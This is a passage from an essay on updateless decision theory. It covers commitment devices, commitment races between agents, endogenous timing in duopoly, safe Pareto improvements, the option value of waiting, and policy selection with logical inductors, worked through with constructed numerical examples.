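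Binding can help here because a contract is often easier to read than a mind. In the original game, a policy of paying is worth $250 if Omega is right 60 percent of the time and $450 if it is always right. An agent that would pay anyway should therefore be willing to spend up to $200 on a visible contract that makes Omega's forecast certain to be right. The proof by Demski and colleagues that binding is never strictly better doesn't apply here, because Omega is more likely to reward an agent with the contract than one that would pay without it.

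### Does an intention bind the later self?

So far, we have assumed that the agent's later self will carry out the policy. That assumption is harder to justify in Transparent Newcomb, where the agent can see inside two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise it is empty.

Once the agent sees the million, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000, so an updateful agent takes both. Before the forecast, the ranking is reversed. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, an agent that takes only the large box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, can expect $990,010. An agent that always takes both can expect $11,000. Greene points out that Parfit's motorist is in the same position, since reaching home is like seeing the box full.

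*On Functional Decision Theory* notes that which agents do better depends on how they are compared. Among agents who see the same contents, whether the box is full or empty, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Agents who would take one box come out ahead only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent finds a full box.

DiGiovanni objects to updateless choice by appealing to time-slice rationality. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, when we judge rationality, the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is not importantly different from the relation between two people. DiGiovanni concludes that the self who thinks about the boxes beforehand and the self who sees them are separate decision-makers. The earlier self should bind the later one if it can, but merely intending that the later self take one box doesn't bind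 it, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

The later self also has no reason of its own to comply. It shares the earlier self's values and is glad of the million, but it is already certain of what the box contains, and leaving the $1,000 cannot make the million any more likely. An updateless agent may answer that it is choosing a policy, and that taking one box is the best policy. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only under a prior that is still uncertain about the box. Using that prior to judge the later self assumes that the later self should still act on it, which is the point in dispute.

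People follow through on many plans they have come to dislike. DiGiovanni's explanation is that something usually still motivates them when the time comes, such as momentum once they have worked up the will to go to the gym, or conscience when they are tempted to reveal a friend's secret. It is harder to imagine feeling bad about taking an extra $1,000 that is in plain sight.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, finds this position odd. In the desert, the motorist would gladly rig up a bomb that would blow off an arm if they later failed to pay, so Carlsmith asks why they wouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which you are the motorist and your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do so, because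 you have already been rescued.

The savings model treats the selves much as DiGiovanni does, since self-0 never relies on self-1 to honor a mere intention. According to *Aggregating utility across time*, the most popular approach in dynamic decision theory is to treat one's future self like a different agent. An agent that fits DiGiovanni's description therefore needs binding for the same reason the saver does.

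Ferrero (2010) disputes this picture of a person in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*. He holds that a decision binds through its rational authority over later conduct, without having to force the agent to do anything, so someone who acts on a past decision is still in rational control. DiGiovanni accepts that we usually act on our intentions, but thinks we do so because nothing relevant has changed. In transparent Newcomb, by contrast, the later self has new information because it has seen the boxes.

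In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz argues that an agent should keep some beliefs that its earlier evidence supported, even if its present evidence does not. Earlier evidence can therefore sometimes override present evidence, but Schwarz's cases involve evidence that has deteriorated, whereas an agent looking into an open box has better evidence than before.

A more direct reply is that an updateless agent's later self scores policies by the same evaluation prior as the earlier self, and so reaches the same answer without obeying anyone. Dai's agent is an algorithm, so a predictor could check its program to see whether it will take one box. This answers DiGiovanni's question of why the earlier self should expect compliance, at least for an agent that really works this way. A person who has read about updateless choice and resolved to practice it may not work this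 way.

The reply doesn't show that the later self is right to choose by that prior. DiGiovanni judges success from the agent's position when it acts, while a defender of updateless choice judges it from the position before the forecast. *On Functional Decision Theory* concedes, about a similar blackmail case, that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

DiGiovanni blames the loss on the earlier self's inability to bind the later one. Greene rejects a similar diagnosis by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Parfit's motorist could also get home by being charming enough to win over any driver, but we don't conclude that motorists left in the desert are being punished for lacking charm. They are left there because the driver foresees that they won't pay. Greene is right that the driver responds to this, but refusing to pay may still be rational even though it leaves the motorist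 stranded.

### Updateless choice as commitment

Much of this dispute disappears if updateless decision theory is a theory of what to commit to and leaves open which act is rational at the moment of choice. An agent could make a single general commitment in advance to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. Before the forecast, it has an ordinary reason to do so, since being a payer will bring it more money. DiGiovanni agrees that convincing yourself of updatelessness may be reasonable ex ante, even if your later self would do better without it.

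The value of a commitment then depends on how likely it is to hold. In a constructed case, a person's resolve to pay Omega will hold with probability h, and Omega knows h and gives the prize on tails with the same probability. The resolve is worth $450 × h in expectation. Even if it feels firm beforehand, a resolve with a 5 percent chance of holding once the person sees heads is worth $22.50.

DiGiovanni worries that people overestimate what their intentions achieve and make sacrifices for commitments that were never real. For example, someone might pay Omega after a long inner struggle, even though Omega had predicted that they would refuse. This person loses $100 on heads and would have received nothing on tails.

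Changing what the later self cares about may be more dependable. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a proud man who would rather suffer a scandal than give in to a blackmailer. A blackmailer who knows this has little reason to try. The man needs neither a commitment device nor updateless reasoning to refuse. But this approach works only where a suitable motive exists. The essay recommends building an agent that cares about other people, and that agent would still take both boxes in transparent Newcomb.

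A commitment also helps only if the agent makes it before the predictor makes its forecast. Greene discusses Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, in which an agent keeps to plans it has actually adopted. Such an agent gains nothing if it first hears of the game after the forecast, unless it had already made a general commitment that covers games of that kind. Greene proposes instead that agents follow the plan that would have been best at the beginning, whether or not they adopted it then.

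An updateless agent may also act on commitments that no earlier self could have wanted. DiGiovanni gives the examples of anthropic problems and logical updatelessness. In anthropic problems, the agent never had an earlier self that didn't yet know whether it would exist. In the logical case, if an agent already knew that a digit of pi was even when it first became able to commit, it never had a reason to commit to paying an Omega that rewards payers only if the digit is odd. An updateless agent whose evaluation prior leaves the digit open will pay anyway, and its reason has to come from that prior, because there was no past self for it to cooperate with.

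## What happens when others react to an early commitment?

In the savings model, self-0 can take as long as it likes to choose a floor, because nobody else responds to its choice. Omega responds to the agent's policy, but it follows a fixed rule and has no demands of its own. When two agents can both commit and each would respond to the other's commitment, each has a reason to commit first.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose by expected consequences alone and disregard how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten a victim it expects to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, even one the other side made only because it foresaw this. The agent therefore yields if it learns that the other side has committed, so it wants to make its own commitment before it learns of the other side's.

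"Before" refers to the order in which each agent learns and chooses, not to clock time. An agent could in principle lose to an opponent that does not exist yet, if the agent predicts that opponent's demand before settling its own. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent that cannot foresee every consequence of those commitments has to decide how long to think before making them, and the race to commit pushes it to stop thinking early.

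### Two drivers who can both commit

In the earlier game of Chicken with a possibly crazy predictor, only Alice could fix a policy in advance. In a constructed version with two such drivers, each can either commit to driving straight before learning anything about the other or wait. A driver who waits yields to one who has committed, and if both wait, neither gains anything. The table gives one driver's payoffs.

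| | The other driver commits | The other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | −10 | 1 |
| Wait | −1 | 0 |

Let r be the probability that the other driver commits blindly. Committing is worth −10r + (1 − r) = 1 − 11r, and waiting is worth −r. Committing is therefore better whenever r is below 0.1.

Suppose each driver believes that r is 0.05. Each values committing at 0.45 and waiting at −0.05, so both commit and crash. Each followed the best policy under its own prior, and an updateless driver would keep to that policy even after seeing the other car.

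The drivers crashed because each put the other's chance of committing at one in twenty, when both were certain to commit. Equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, rules this out by requiring each player's belief about the other to be correct. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver commits and the other waits. In the third, each commits with probability 0.1, so they crash in one game out of a hundred.

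A driver might try to do better by checking whether the other has committed, and committing only if the other has not. If r stays at 0.05 regardless, this policy is worth 1 − 2r = 0.90, twice as much as committing blindly, as Good's theorem about free information would suggest. But another driver who forecasts the policy can exploit it by committing first. If a driver who would otherwise have waited does this with probability d, checking is worth 0.90 − 1.9d, which is less than committing blindly once d exceeds about 0.24.

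An updateless driver could look and still drive straight, so looking would do it no strategic harm but would not save it from a crash.

Agents can also end up in conflict while trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about commitment races for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so they go to war when they meet years later.

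These standards can lead to quite different divisions. In a constructed example, two parties divide 100 units, of which the second can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each party 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two thirds, so the first party receives 66.7 and the second 33.3. If each holds out for the standard that favors it, their demands total 116.7 units, more than the 100 available, and both get nothing.

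Kokotajlo expects capable agents to weigh the benefits of further thought before making such commitments, but to commit sooner than they otherwise should because others may be learning about them. When they commit, they may be less wise than a person who can see the bad outcome coming. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big, but recalls resolving to be updateless on first hearing of the idea, and is now glad that the resolution could not be binding.

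### Firms that choose when to move

Economists have studied a milder version of this race. According to van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, Thomas Schelling saw in 1960 that a player might not commit for fear that the other would too. Hamilton and Slutsky (1988; journal version 1990), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, modeled the choice of when to move as a game. In their action-commitment game, each of two firms chooses its output in one of two periods. A firm that waits sees any output the other chose in the first period, but firms that move in the same period choose without seeing each other's output.

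This example applies van Damme and Hurkens's formulas to made-up numbers. The price is 20 minus total output, and one firm's cost per unit is 8 while the other's is 6. "Committing" means choosing the output that would be best for a firm if it were the only leader.

| | Profit of the high-cost firm | Profit of the low-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 11.1 | 28.4 |
| Only the high-cost firm commits | 12.5 | 20.3 |
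| Only the low-cost firm commits | 4.0 | 32.0 |
| Both commit | −5.0 | 8.0 |

The payoffs have the same structure as Chicken. Each firm gains by leading alone, and both suffer if both try to lead. The full game, in which a firm may choose any output, has three pure-strategy equilibria. In two of them, one firm leads while the other waits. In the third, both move early and produce the moderate output they would choose in an ordinary simultaneous game. Hamilton and Slutsky discard the third because waiting is never worse for a firm than committing to that moderate output and is sometimes better. They therefore predict that one firm will lead, but not which one.

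Van Damme and Hurkens argue that the low-cost firm will commit first, because it risks less by doing so. If each firm can only commit or wait, the high-cost firm should commit only if it thinks the probability that its rival will commit is below 0.13. For the low-cost firm, the limit is about 0.22. To predict the outcome from such differences, they use a procedure that assigns each firm an initial belief about the other and adjusts both beliefs until they form an equilibrium. Both firms have to derive these beliefs from the same known payoffs in the same way.

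Uncertain demand gives firms a reason to wait even if they don't fear their rival. Spencer and Brander's *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (1992) models firms that can move early, where an early mover learns whether its rival is also moving early and then chooses its output. According to van Damme and Hurkens's summary of the results, similar firms both move early when uncertainty is low and both wait when it is high. A firm that knows much more about demand than its rival may become the leader.

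In a constructed example, both firms have a cost of 8, and the price is still 20 minus total output, plus a shock that is equally likely to raise or lower it by the same amount. Firms see the shock only in the second period. The table gives one firm's expected profit.

| Size of the shock | Early, rival late | Late, rival late | Early, rival early | Late, rival early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 11.25 |
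| 6 | 18 | 20 | 16 | 18 |

Whatever its rival does, each firm does better by waiting if the shock is larger and by moving early if it is smaller. With the smaller shock, both therefore move early and earn 16, although they would earn 17 if both waited. They lose some flexibility, but neither floods the market in the hope of leading alone, because each learns that the other is also moving early.

Experiments give the theory mixed support. Huck, Müller and Normann tested the action-commitment game in *To commit or not to commit* (2002). Very rarely did one firm lead and the other follow. Players often produced the same moderate amounts, and sometimes they colluded. In *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (2005), Fonseca, Müller and Normann tested Hamilton and Slutsky's other game, in which firms first announce when they will produce. The theory predicts that both firms will choose the first period,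 but a substantial share of players chose the second.

*A cognitive hierarchy model of behavior in the action commitment game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2014) reanalyzed the data of Huck, Müller and Normann with a model in which players make mistakes and differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other. This model fitted the data better than an equilibrium model with mistakes added. Assuming that players have correct beliefs about each other therefore seems unwise even in a laboratory, where everyone has read the same rules.

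### What depends on shared beliefs

In these models, the rules and payoffs of the game are common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. The firms may be unsure about demand, but they agree on how likely each level is. Two updateless agents may have neither this common knowledge nor this agreement, because each has its own evaluation prior.

The rule for a single player still holds, so a driver should commit when its own estimate of r is below 0.1, whatever the other driver believes. The advice to wait under a large shock also holds, because it depends on the firm's own estimate of the shock and not on a forecast of its rival's timing. If one firm expects a shock of 3 and its rival expects a shock of 6, the firm expecting 3 moves early and its rival waits, so their different estimates determine who leads.

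Predictions about the pair are less reliable. If each firm in the action-commitment example believes there is a 0.1 chance that the other will commit, both commit, and the low-cost firm's smaller risk does not decide the outcome. The high-cost firm loses 5, and the low-cost firm earns 8 instead of the 28.4 it could have earned if both had waited. In equilibrium, the two drivers crash at most one time in a hundred, but this limit also no longer holds when their beliefs about each other can be wrong.

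### Would competent agents race?

If Yudkowsky is right that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, it has no reason to rush its decision to avoid learning something, because it can learn of a rival's commitment and still not yield.

Either driver could randomize, as Alice could against her predictor. If a driver responds to a commitment by driving straight with a probability just above 1/11, that is enough to deter a rival that forecasts this policy. Against a rival that commits without forecasting, the driver loses about 1.8 on average, compared with 1 from always yielding.

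In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that agents with different priors will choose different policies, and nothing ensures that these policies are compatible. A plan to punish unfair commitments works between two agents only if they agree on which commitments are unfair. Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve this by itself. As a Go player improves, it gets easier for them to beat a human but not a copy of themselves. More capable agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a larger share. Soto allows that the first ability might grow much faster, but thinks this assumption needs its own argument.

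A commenter on Soto's post proposes that agents update on everything they compute and remain updateless only about what they observe. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so their races to commit would end sensibly. Soto replies that the line between computation and observation may not be sharp. A more serious problem is that an agent following this rule may meet others that do not. Soto would be content to give up the possible advantage of ignoring one's own calculations if everyone else did, but agents may commit before their beliefs have had time to converge.

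In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. That conclusion seems right. Yudkowsky is right about what each agent can do according to its own prior, but whether two such agents avoid a crash depends on how their priors compare, which the definition of an updateless agent doesn't specify.

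### Making commitments wait

Spencer and Brander's firms avoid the worst outcome because each learns of the other's timing while it can still adjust. One proposed protocol for commitment races is meant to give agents the same opportunity. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain network or an international body, and can withdraw them until a fixed period has passed, when they become binding. An agent whose commitment becomes final later may make its decision depend on what the earlier agent decides.

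Suppose two drivers register commitments to drive straight, one second apart, before either has seen the other's. Without a delay, they would crash. With a one-minute delay, both discover the conflict, and the system's record shows who committed first. The second driver can submit the decision "withdraw if the first driver does not." The first driver keeps its commitment, so the second yields. The first gets a payoff of 1 and the second gets −1, instead of −10 each.

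The agents submit their final decisions sealed, because a driver who could prove early that it would never withdraw would start a new race. For the same reason, the protocol lets anyone who learns a sealed decision too soon cancel the commitment. A driver could still get around this safeguard by announcing its decision and paying a trusted intermediary to seal and submit it without revealing the contents. The second driver may also refuse to withdraw, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

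The larger difficulty is getting agents to use the registry at all, since a commitment made elsewhere can bind at once. This is worse with updateless agents because their policies follow from their priors, so a predictor can forecast an unregistered policy and respond to it without waiting out the registry's delay on contracts.

Agents might instead attach their own condition, and commit to driving straight unless the other has also committed. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), explains that this may not help, because the other side can see that the agent will give way to an incompatible demand, and so has a reason to make such a demand. Each agent may then prefer to commit unconditionally.

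### Making a crash less costly

DiGiovanni wrote the agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. The agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every agent at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. If p is the agents' original strategies and f is the change, every agent must do at least as well under f(p) as under p, for every p in the set considered.

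*Safe* refers to that last condition. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who must decide whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or a trivial game that pays each of them $5. The better game for them may depend on how they would play Chicken, so the trivial game need not be a safe improvement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) avoids predicting play by matching the outcomes of one game with those of another. It assumes, for instance, that if two games have the same structure and neither contains a strictly dominated action, players will reach corresponding outcomes in both. The second game is a safe Pareto improvement if its outcomes are never worse for anyone than the corresponding outcomes of the first, and are sometimes better.

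The two drivers could, for example, adopt such an improvement by agreeing that whenever they would have crashed, their cars will stop automatically and each driver will pay a penalty worth 2. Every other outcome stays the same. If both commit because they believe r is 0.05, each loses 2 instead of 10, and they don't have to agree on who should have yielded.

The safety device helps only if the drivers commit no more often than before. Once a collision means a loss of 2, committing is worth 1 − 3r, so a driver who recalculates will commit whenever r is below 0.5, rather than 0.1. Two drivers who each believe r is 0.2 would have waited without the device and received 0. With it, they recalculate, both commit, and each loses 2.

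DiGiovanni therefore considers two restrictions. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as if the other side had not taken part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known in advance of a refusal, meets the first restriction but not the second. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second is necessary.

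Agents can build an improvement through renegotiation. Each agent makes its original demand, and if the demands conflict, each proposes a less destructive outcome, which takes effect if the proposals match. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs of this kind. According to the agenda, the paper finds conditions under which each agent prefers to use the same improvement, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. For the two drivers, this would limit the loss from a conflict to 1.

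The conditions bring back part of the original problem, because an agent's beliefs about the other side still affect whether it joins, even though the benefit of joint participation doesn't depend on them. The agents must be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. They must also expect that an agent that refuses the improvement will not bargain harder against those that accept it.

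Another method is a surrogate goal. An agent gives its successor a new concern, chosen so that damage to it does not harm what the agent originally cared about. If the successor gives in to threats against the new concern as readily as it would have to threats against the old one, or slightly more so, a threatener has reason to target the new concern. If the threatener then carries out the threat, it does less harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and later developed it into the more general theory.

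The agenda gives reasons both to delay commitments and to make them early. Early commitments are dangerous because two AI systems could each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource before either could verify what the other had done. A hasty commitment could also rule out a safe improvement that the agent has not yet considered. But surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If the agent sets its successor's demands first, it has no stake in the threats the successor will face and may demand too much.

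The published results on renegotiation assume that agents commit independently of each other, so they do not cover cases where one agent commits first. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument does not need this assumption, but says that this requires more precise checking. If improvements are harder to arrange after one side has committed, an agent that commits second could lose the chance to arrange them.

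The agenda treats resolving to follow updateless decision theory as itself a commitment. An agent that resolved to do this before it had conceived of safe Pareto improvements could therefore rule them out unintentionally, unless its policy let it revise its prior when it became aware of new possibilities.

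## How long should an agent wait before fixing its policy?

An agent that fixes its policy early may rule out options it has not yet thought of, but if it waits, others may settle their plans first. Economists have an exact rule for a simpler version of this choice, in which a decision-maker can act now or later, cannot undo the act, and will learn something useful in between.

### The value of waiting

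In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed this choice for decisions about the environment. Suppose a planner can dam a wild valley this year, or leave it alone and decide next year, after finding out how much people value it. The dam is permanent. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of leaving the valley alone this year as

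B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

Here B₁(0) is this year's benefit from the untouched valley, θ is the news that arrives before next year's decision, and B₂ is the later benefit without the dam (0) or with it (1).

A planner who ignores the coming news would calculate the average of B₂ with the dam and the average without it, then use the larger. That figure never exceeds the correct one, for the same reason that a free observation never hurts in Good's theorem. Economists call the difference quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Fisher admits to having left it out, as generations of cost-benefit analysts have.

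Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a similar theory of business investment in a 1994 book, and Fisher shows that the two theories are formally equivalent. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. The factory makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year on it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

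The $86 gain from waiting is the net result of two effects. If the firm waited a year and then built whatever the price, it would make about $27.30 less than by building now, because its profits would start later. But the freedom to drop the project if the price falls is worth about $113.60. The firm should wait as long as what it expects to learn is worth more than the delay costs. If the factory cost less than about $642, the firm should build at once. Pindyck adds that some firms have to invest quickly to keep competitors out.

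### Choosing when to bind

An agent deciding when to fix its policy is in much the same position as a firm that fears a rival. In a constructed example, an agent can bind itself to a policy at step 0, 1, 2 and so on. Binding at step t brings a strategic gain of 30 × 0.8^t, which shrinks over time because other parties gradually settle their own plans. The agent also expects to lose 40 × 0.5^t through mistakes in the policy, because each step of thinking halves the expected loss. The last two columns show the same choice for agents whose expected loss starts at 20 and at 5.

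| Step | Strategic gain | Net value, error cost starting at 40 | Starting at 20 | Starting at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00 | −10.00 | 10.00 | 25.00 |
| 1 | 24.00 | 4.00 | 14.00 | 21.50 |
| 2 | 19.20 | 9.20 | 14.20 | 17.95 |
| 3 | 15.36 | 10.36 | 12.86 | 14.74 |
| 4 | 12.29 | 9.79 | 11.04 | 11.98 |

An agent with an initial error cost of 40 does best to commit at step 3. Waiting from step 2 to step 3 reduces its error cost by 5 and its strategic gain by 3.84. Waiting until step 4 would reduce the error cost by only another 2.50 and the strategic gain by another 3.07. With an initial error cost of 20, the best step is 2, and with 5 the agent should commit at once.

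Once we supply a prior, the economists' rule also applies to the choice of when to bind. But the error cost in that rule is the agent's own estimate of how bad its beliefs are, and that estimate can be wrong. Suppose the true initial cost is 40. An agent that believes it is 20 commits at step 2 and gets 9.20, slightly below the best possible 10.36. An agent that believes it is 5 commits at step 0, expecting 25, and gets −10. An overestimate is easier to correct, because while the agent waits it may discover that its beliefs are better than it estimated and commit sooner than planned.

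Committing too soon does less harm if the agent can partly undo the commitment. Pindyck notes that a firm can resell cars and office equipment, though for well below the purchase price. Similarly, the open-minded agents of Macé and colleagues can revise their prior to recover part of what they would have lost through a hasty policy, though an opponent who foresees this may concede less.

### Deciding how long to decide

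The agent has to choose how long to think without knowing what the thinking will reveal. In another constructed case, it knows that the initial error cost is either 40 or 5, and that one step of thinking will reveal which. Let p be the probability it assigns to 40. Committing at once is worth 25 − 35p. If the agent thinks for one step first, it can then commit immediately if the cost is 5, which is worth 21.50, or wait until step 3 if the cost is 40, which is worth 10.36. This plan is worth 21.50 − 11.14p, which is better than committing at once when p is above about 0.15.

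At p = 0.5, using the step is worth 15.93 and committing at once is worth 7.50. At p = 0.1, the agent commits at once and never learns whether its confidence was justified. It could take another step to check whether 0.1 is sensible, but whether that seems worthwhile depends on how reliable it already thinks the figure is. Any decision about how long to think relies on the agent's current beliefs, so at some point it has to act on a prior it has not examined.

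Pindyck's firm avoids this regress because the example specifies the two future prices and their probabilities. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* refines its probabilities for mathematical claims through further computation, but it doesn't solve the regress because it has no procedure for deciding what to compute.

One commenter on Abram Demski's 2019 post *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* suggests that a very capable agent should, by default, look for flaws in its decision theory before it spends much computation on particular decisions, because any decision theory we write down may have flaws that others can exploit. An agent that follows this advice assumes that errors would do a lot of harm. The advice is probably sound where delay does little harm, but the commenter acknowledges that an agent that thinks for a long time can become too hard to predict and so lose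 a chance to cooperate.

### Computing late and scoring early

In an economic commitment, the firm decides on a single date, using the information it has then. The widget firm judges the factory by today's price if it builds today, and by next year's price if it waits a year. It would gain nothing by waiting for the news and then deciding as though it had not arrived.

An updateless agent must consider both when it computes its policy and when it held the beliefs it uses to evaluate that policy. In Omega's game, it does all its calculations after seeing heads, but uses its beliefs from before the toss, which give paying an expected value of $450. It therefore doesn't need to have thought of the game before the toss.

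If the other party responds to whatever policy the agent will eventually compute, thinking longer does not reduce the strategic gain. In the constructed timing problem, the gain then stays at 30, and the net value at step t is 30 − 40 × 0.5^t. This rises from 25 at step 3 to 29.96 at step 10, so the agent should keep calculating until it has to act, and it has no reason to join a race to commit.

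The agent must hurry again if the predictor cannot follow its whole calculation. Suppose the predictor can reproduce only the first two steps of the agent's thinking and gives nothing to an agent that has not settled its policy by then. The agent should fix its policy at step 2, for a net value of 30 − 10 = 20. It now faces a deadline, set by the predictor's abilities, instead of a steady loss from delay. Similarly, if the other party ignores the agent's reasoning and looks only for a signed contract, the agent must sign before the other party looks.

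Logical uncertainty causes a deeper difficulty. An agent can easily set aside how a coin landed, because it doesn't need the result to work out which policy is best. If Omega uses a digit of pi, however, the thinking that improves the policy may also reveal the digit, and the agent would have to stop before that happens. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one commenter objects that an agent too weak to compute such a fact is also too weak to prove that it is hard to compute, so the agent can never rule out that a little more thinking would reveal it. Demski replies that the agent could make a good guess from experience or from the assumptions that cryptographers rely on. That seems right for a distant digit of pi, though the agent is then using its early beliefs to estimate how long those beliefs will last.

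Two updateless agents that respond to each other cannot both compute late. Demski describes such an agent as wanting the option of moving first, because deciding earlier is always better if the agent can decide to wait. But choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing an act, and an agent that wants to settle its policy before others do has less time to think it through.

### Choosing a policy from unfinished beliefs

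For a limited agent, Demski proposed choosing a policy with a logical inductor that has run for only a short time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a logical inductor as a market. Each day, the reasoner sets prices for a finite list of mathematical sentences, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50 percent. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling at the day's prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that a computer can run efficiently makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

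For example, suppose the market kept charging 30 cents for shares in claims that a particular distant digit of pi is a 7. A trader could sell a share in each claim. About one in ten would pay out, so the trader would earn about 20 cents per share for as long as the market made this mistake. A logical inductor therefore has to bring the price down to about 10 cents, and it can do so well before the theorem prover reaches the digits.

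Garrabrant and colleagues report that a computer program can meet this standard for any theorem prover of this kind. They also report that the program expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, which is a reason to wait. But the guarantees concern the long run and do not establish how good the prices are on any particular early day.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski divides the agent's thinking into two periods. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time and uses the early prices to choose a policy, which is a program that maps later prices to an act. It then runs the inductor for the remaining time and does what the policy prescribes. The agent therefore doesn't have to predict the later prices when it chooses the policy.

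Suppose the agent has a million steps of computation and chooses its policy at step 100. Omega's game depends on a digit of pi that takes 5,000 steps to compute. At step 100, odd and even look equally likely, so the agent adopts a policy of paying and keeps to it even after computing the digit. If it had waited until step 20,000 to choose, it would have known the digit and refused to pay.

The same method works for Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent can calculate the predictor's forecast before choosing between one box and two. If the predictor can run the market for 10,000 steps, it can reproduce the choice the agent makes at step 100 and respond to it, so the agent does best by choosing a policy of taking one box.

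With this method, the agent again selects and scores its policy at the same time, step 100, so the economists' trade-off returns. As in the primality example, Demski offers no principle for where to stop, and calls the method a "dirty trick" that gives no insight into how early is early enough.

An agent that compares many policies using rough early estimates is also likely to overrate the policy that scores highest. Demski proposes adding candidate policies slowly. This gives traders time to profit by betting that the leading policies will disappoint, and their bets correct the policies' prices.

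In principle, the agent could use its early beliefs to choose a policy of thinking longer before it settles anything important. Demski points out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that this works only if the early beliefs reflect how poor they are. A logical inductor's early beliefs come with essentially no guarantee of this, so it could resemble the agent that estimated its error cost at 5. Ideally, the early beliefs would already allow for everything that later thinking might reveal, but Demski knew of no way to construct such beliefs.

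A commenter on the 2017 post proposes adding stages. A very early market would choose how to use a slightly later one, which would choose how to use the final one. Another commenter replies that each added stage gives more protection against learning the wrong thing too soon, but leaves the first decision to a market that has learned even less. This second commenter says no general solution exists unless the agent already knows which information it wants to use.

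*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) gives a partial rule for cases where the agent does know this. Omega will pay $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided the agent would have handed over $1 if the bit were 0. The agent may first look at a clue, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the hidden bit 75 percent of the time. Paying regardless of the clue is worth 50 cents on average. Paying only when the clue is 1 is worth 62.5 cents, so the agent should look before choosing its policy.

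As with the trial tosses of the weighted coin, this holds only if Omega keeps the actual clue fixed when working out what the agent would have done. The rule is to learn everything the predictor will hold fixed and then choose a policy. The proof is Good's argument with policies in place of acts. The proof assumes ordinary probabilities, though, and according to the post, it is doubtful that anyone can cleanly change one mathematical fact while holding the rest of mathematics fixed.

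Even a good stopping point would leave some problems unsolved. In one that Demski calls Troll Bridge, the agent occasionally experiments to find out what its options are worth, and a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as an experiment. According to a proof sketch that Demski had not checked in detail, the agent eventually convinces itself to avoid the bridge at all other times, however slowly the first period of thinking lengthens. Policy selection also locks the agent into the policy it chooses. That policy may be sophisticated enough to compute what other policies would do and copy them, but nothing ensures this. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without coming to regret its earlier choice, and doubts that policy selection will produce one.

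### How far back should the prior go?

The researcher Cole Wyeth spent a week discussing with updateless decision theorists how early the evaluation prior should be, and found no agreement. On the strongest view, it should date from before the agent existed, because someone may have studied the agent's code when deciding whether to create it. For example, in Demski's 2017 post, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting them is worse for the agent than not planting them, but better than never existing. To choose a policy of planting them, the agent may have to decide before it has worked out that it exists.

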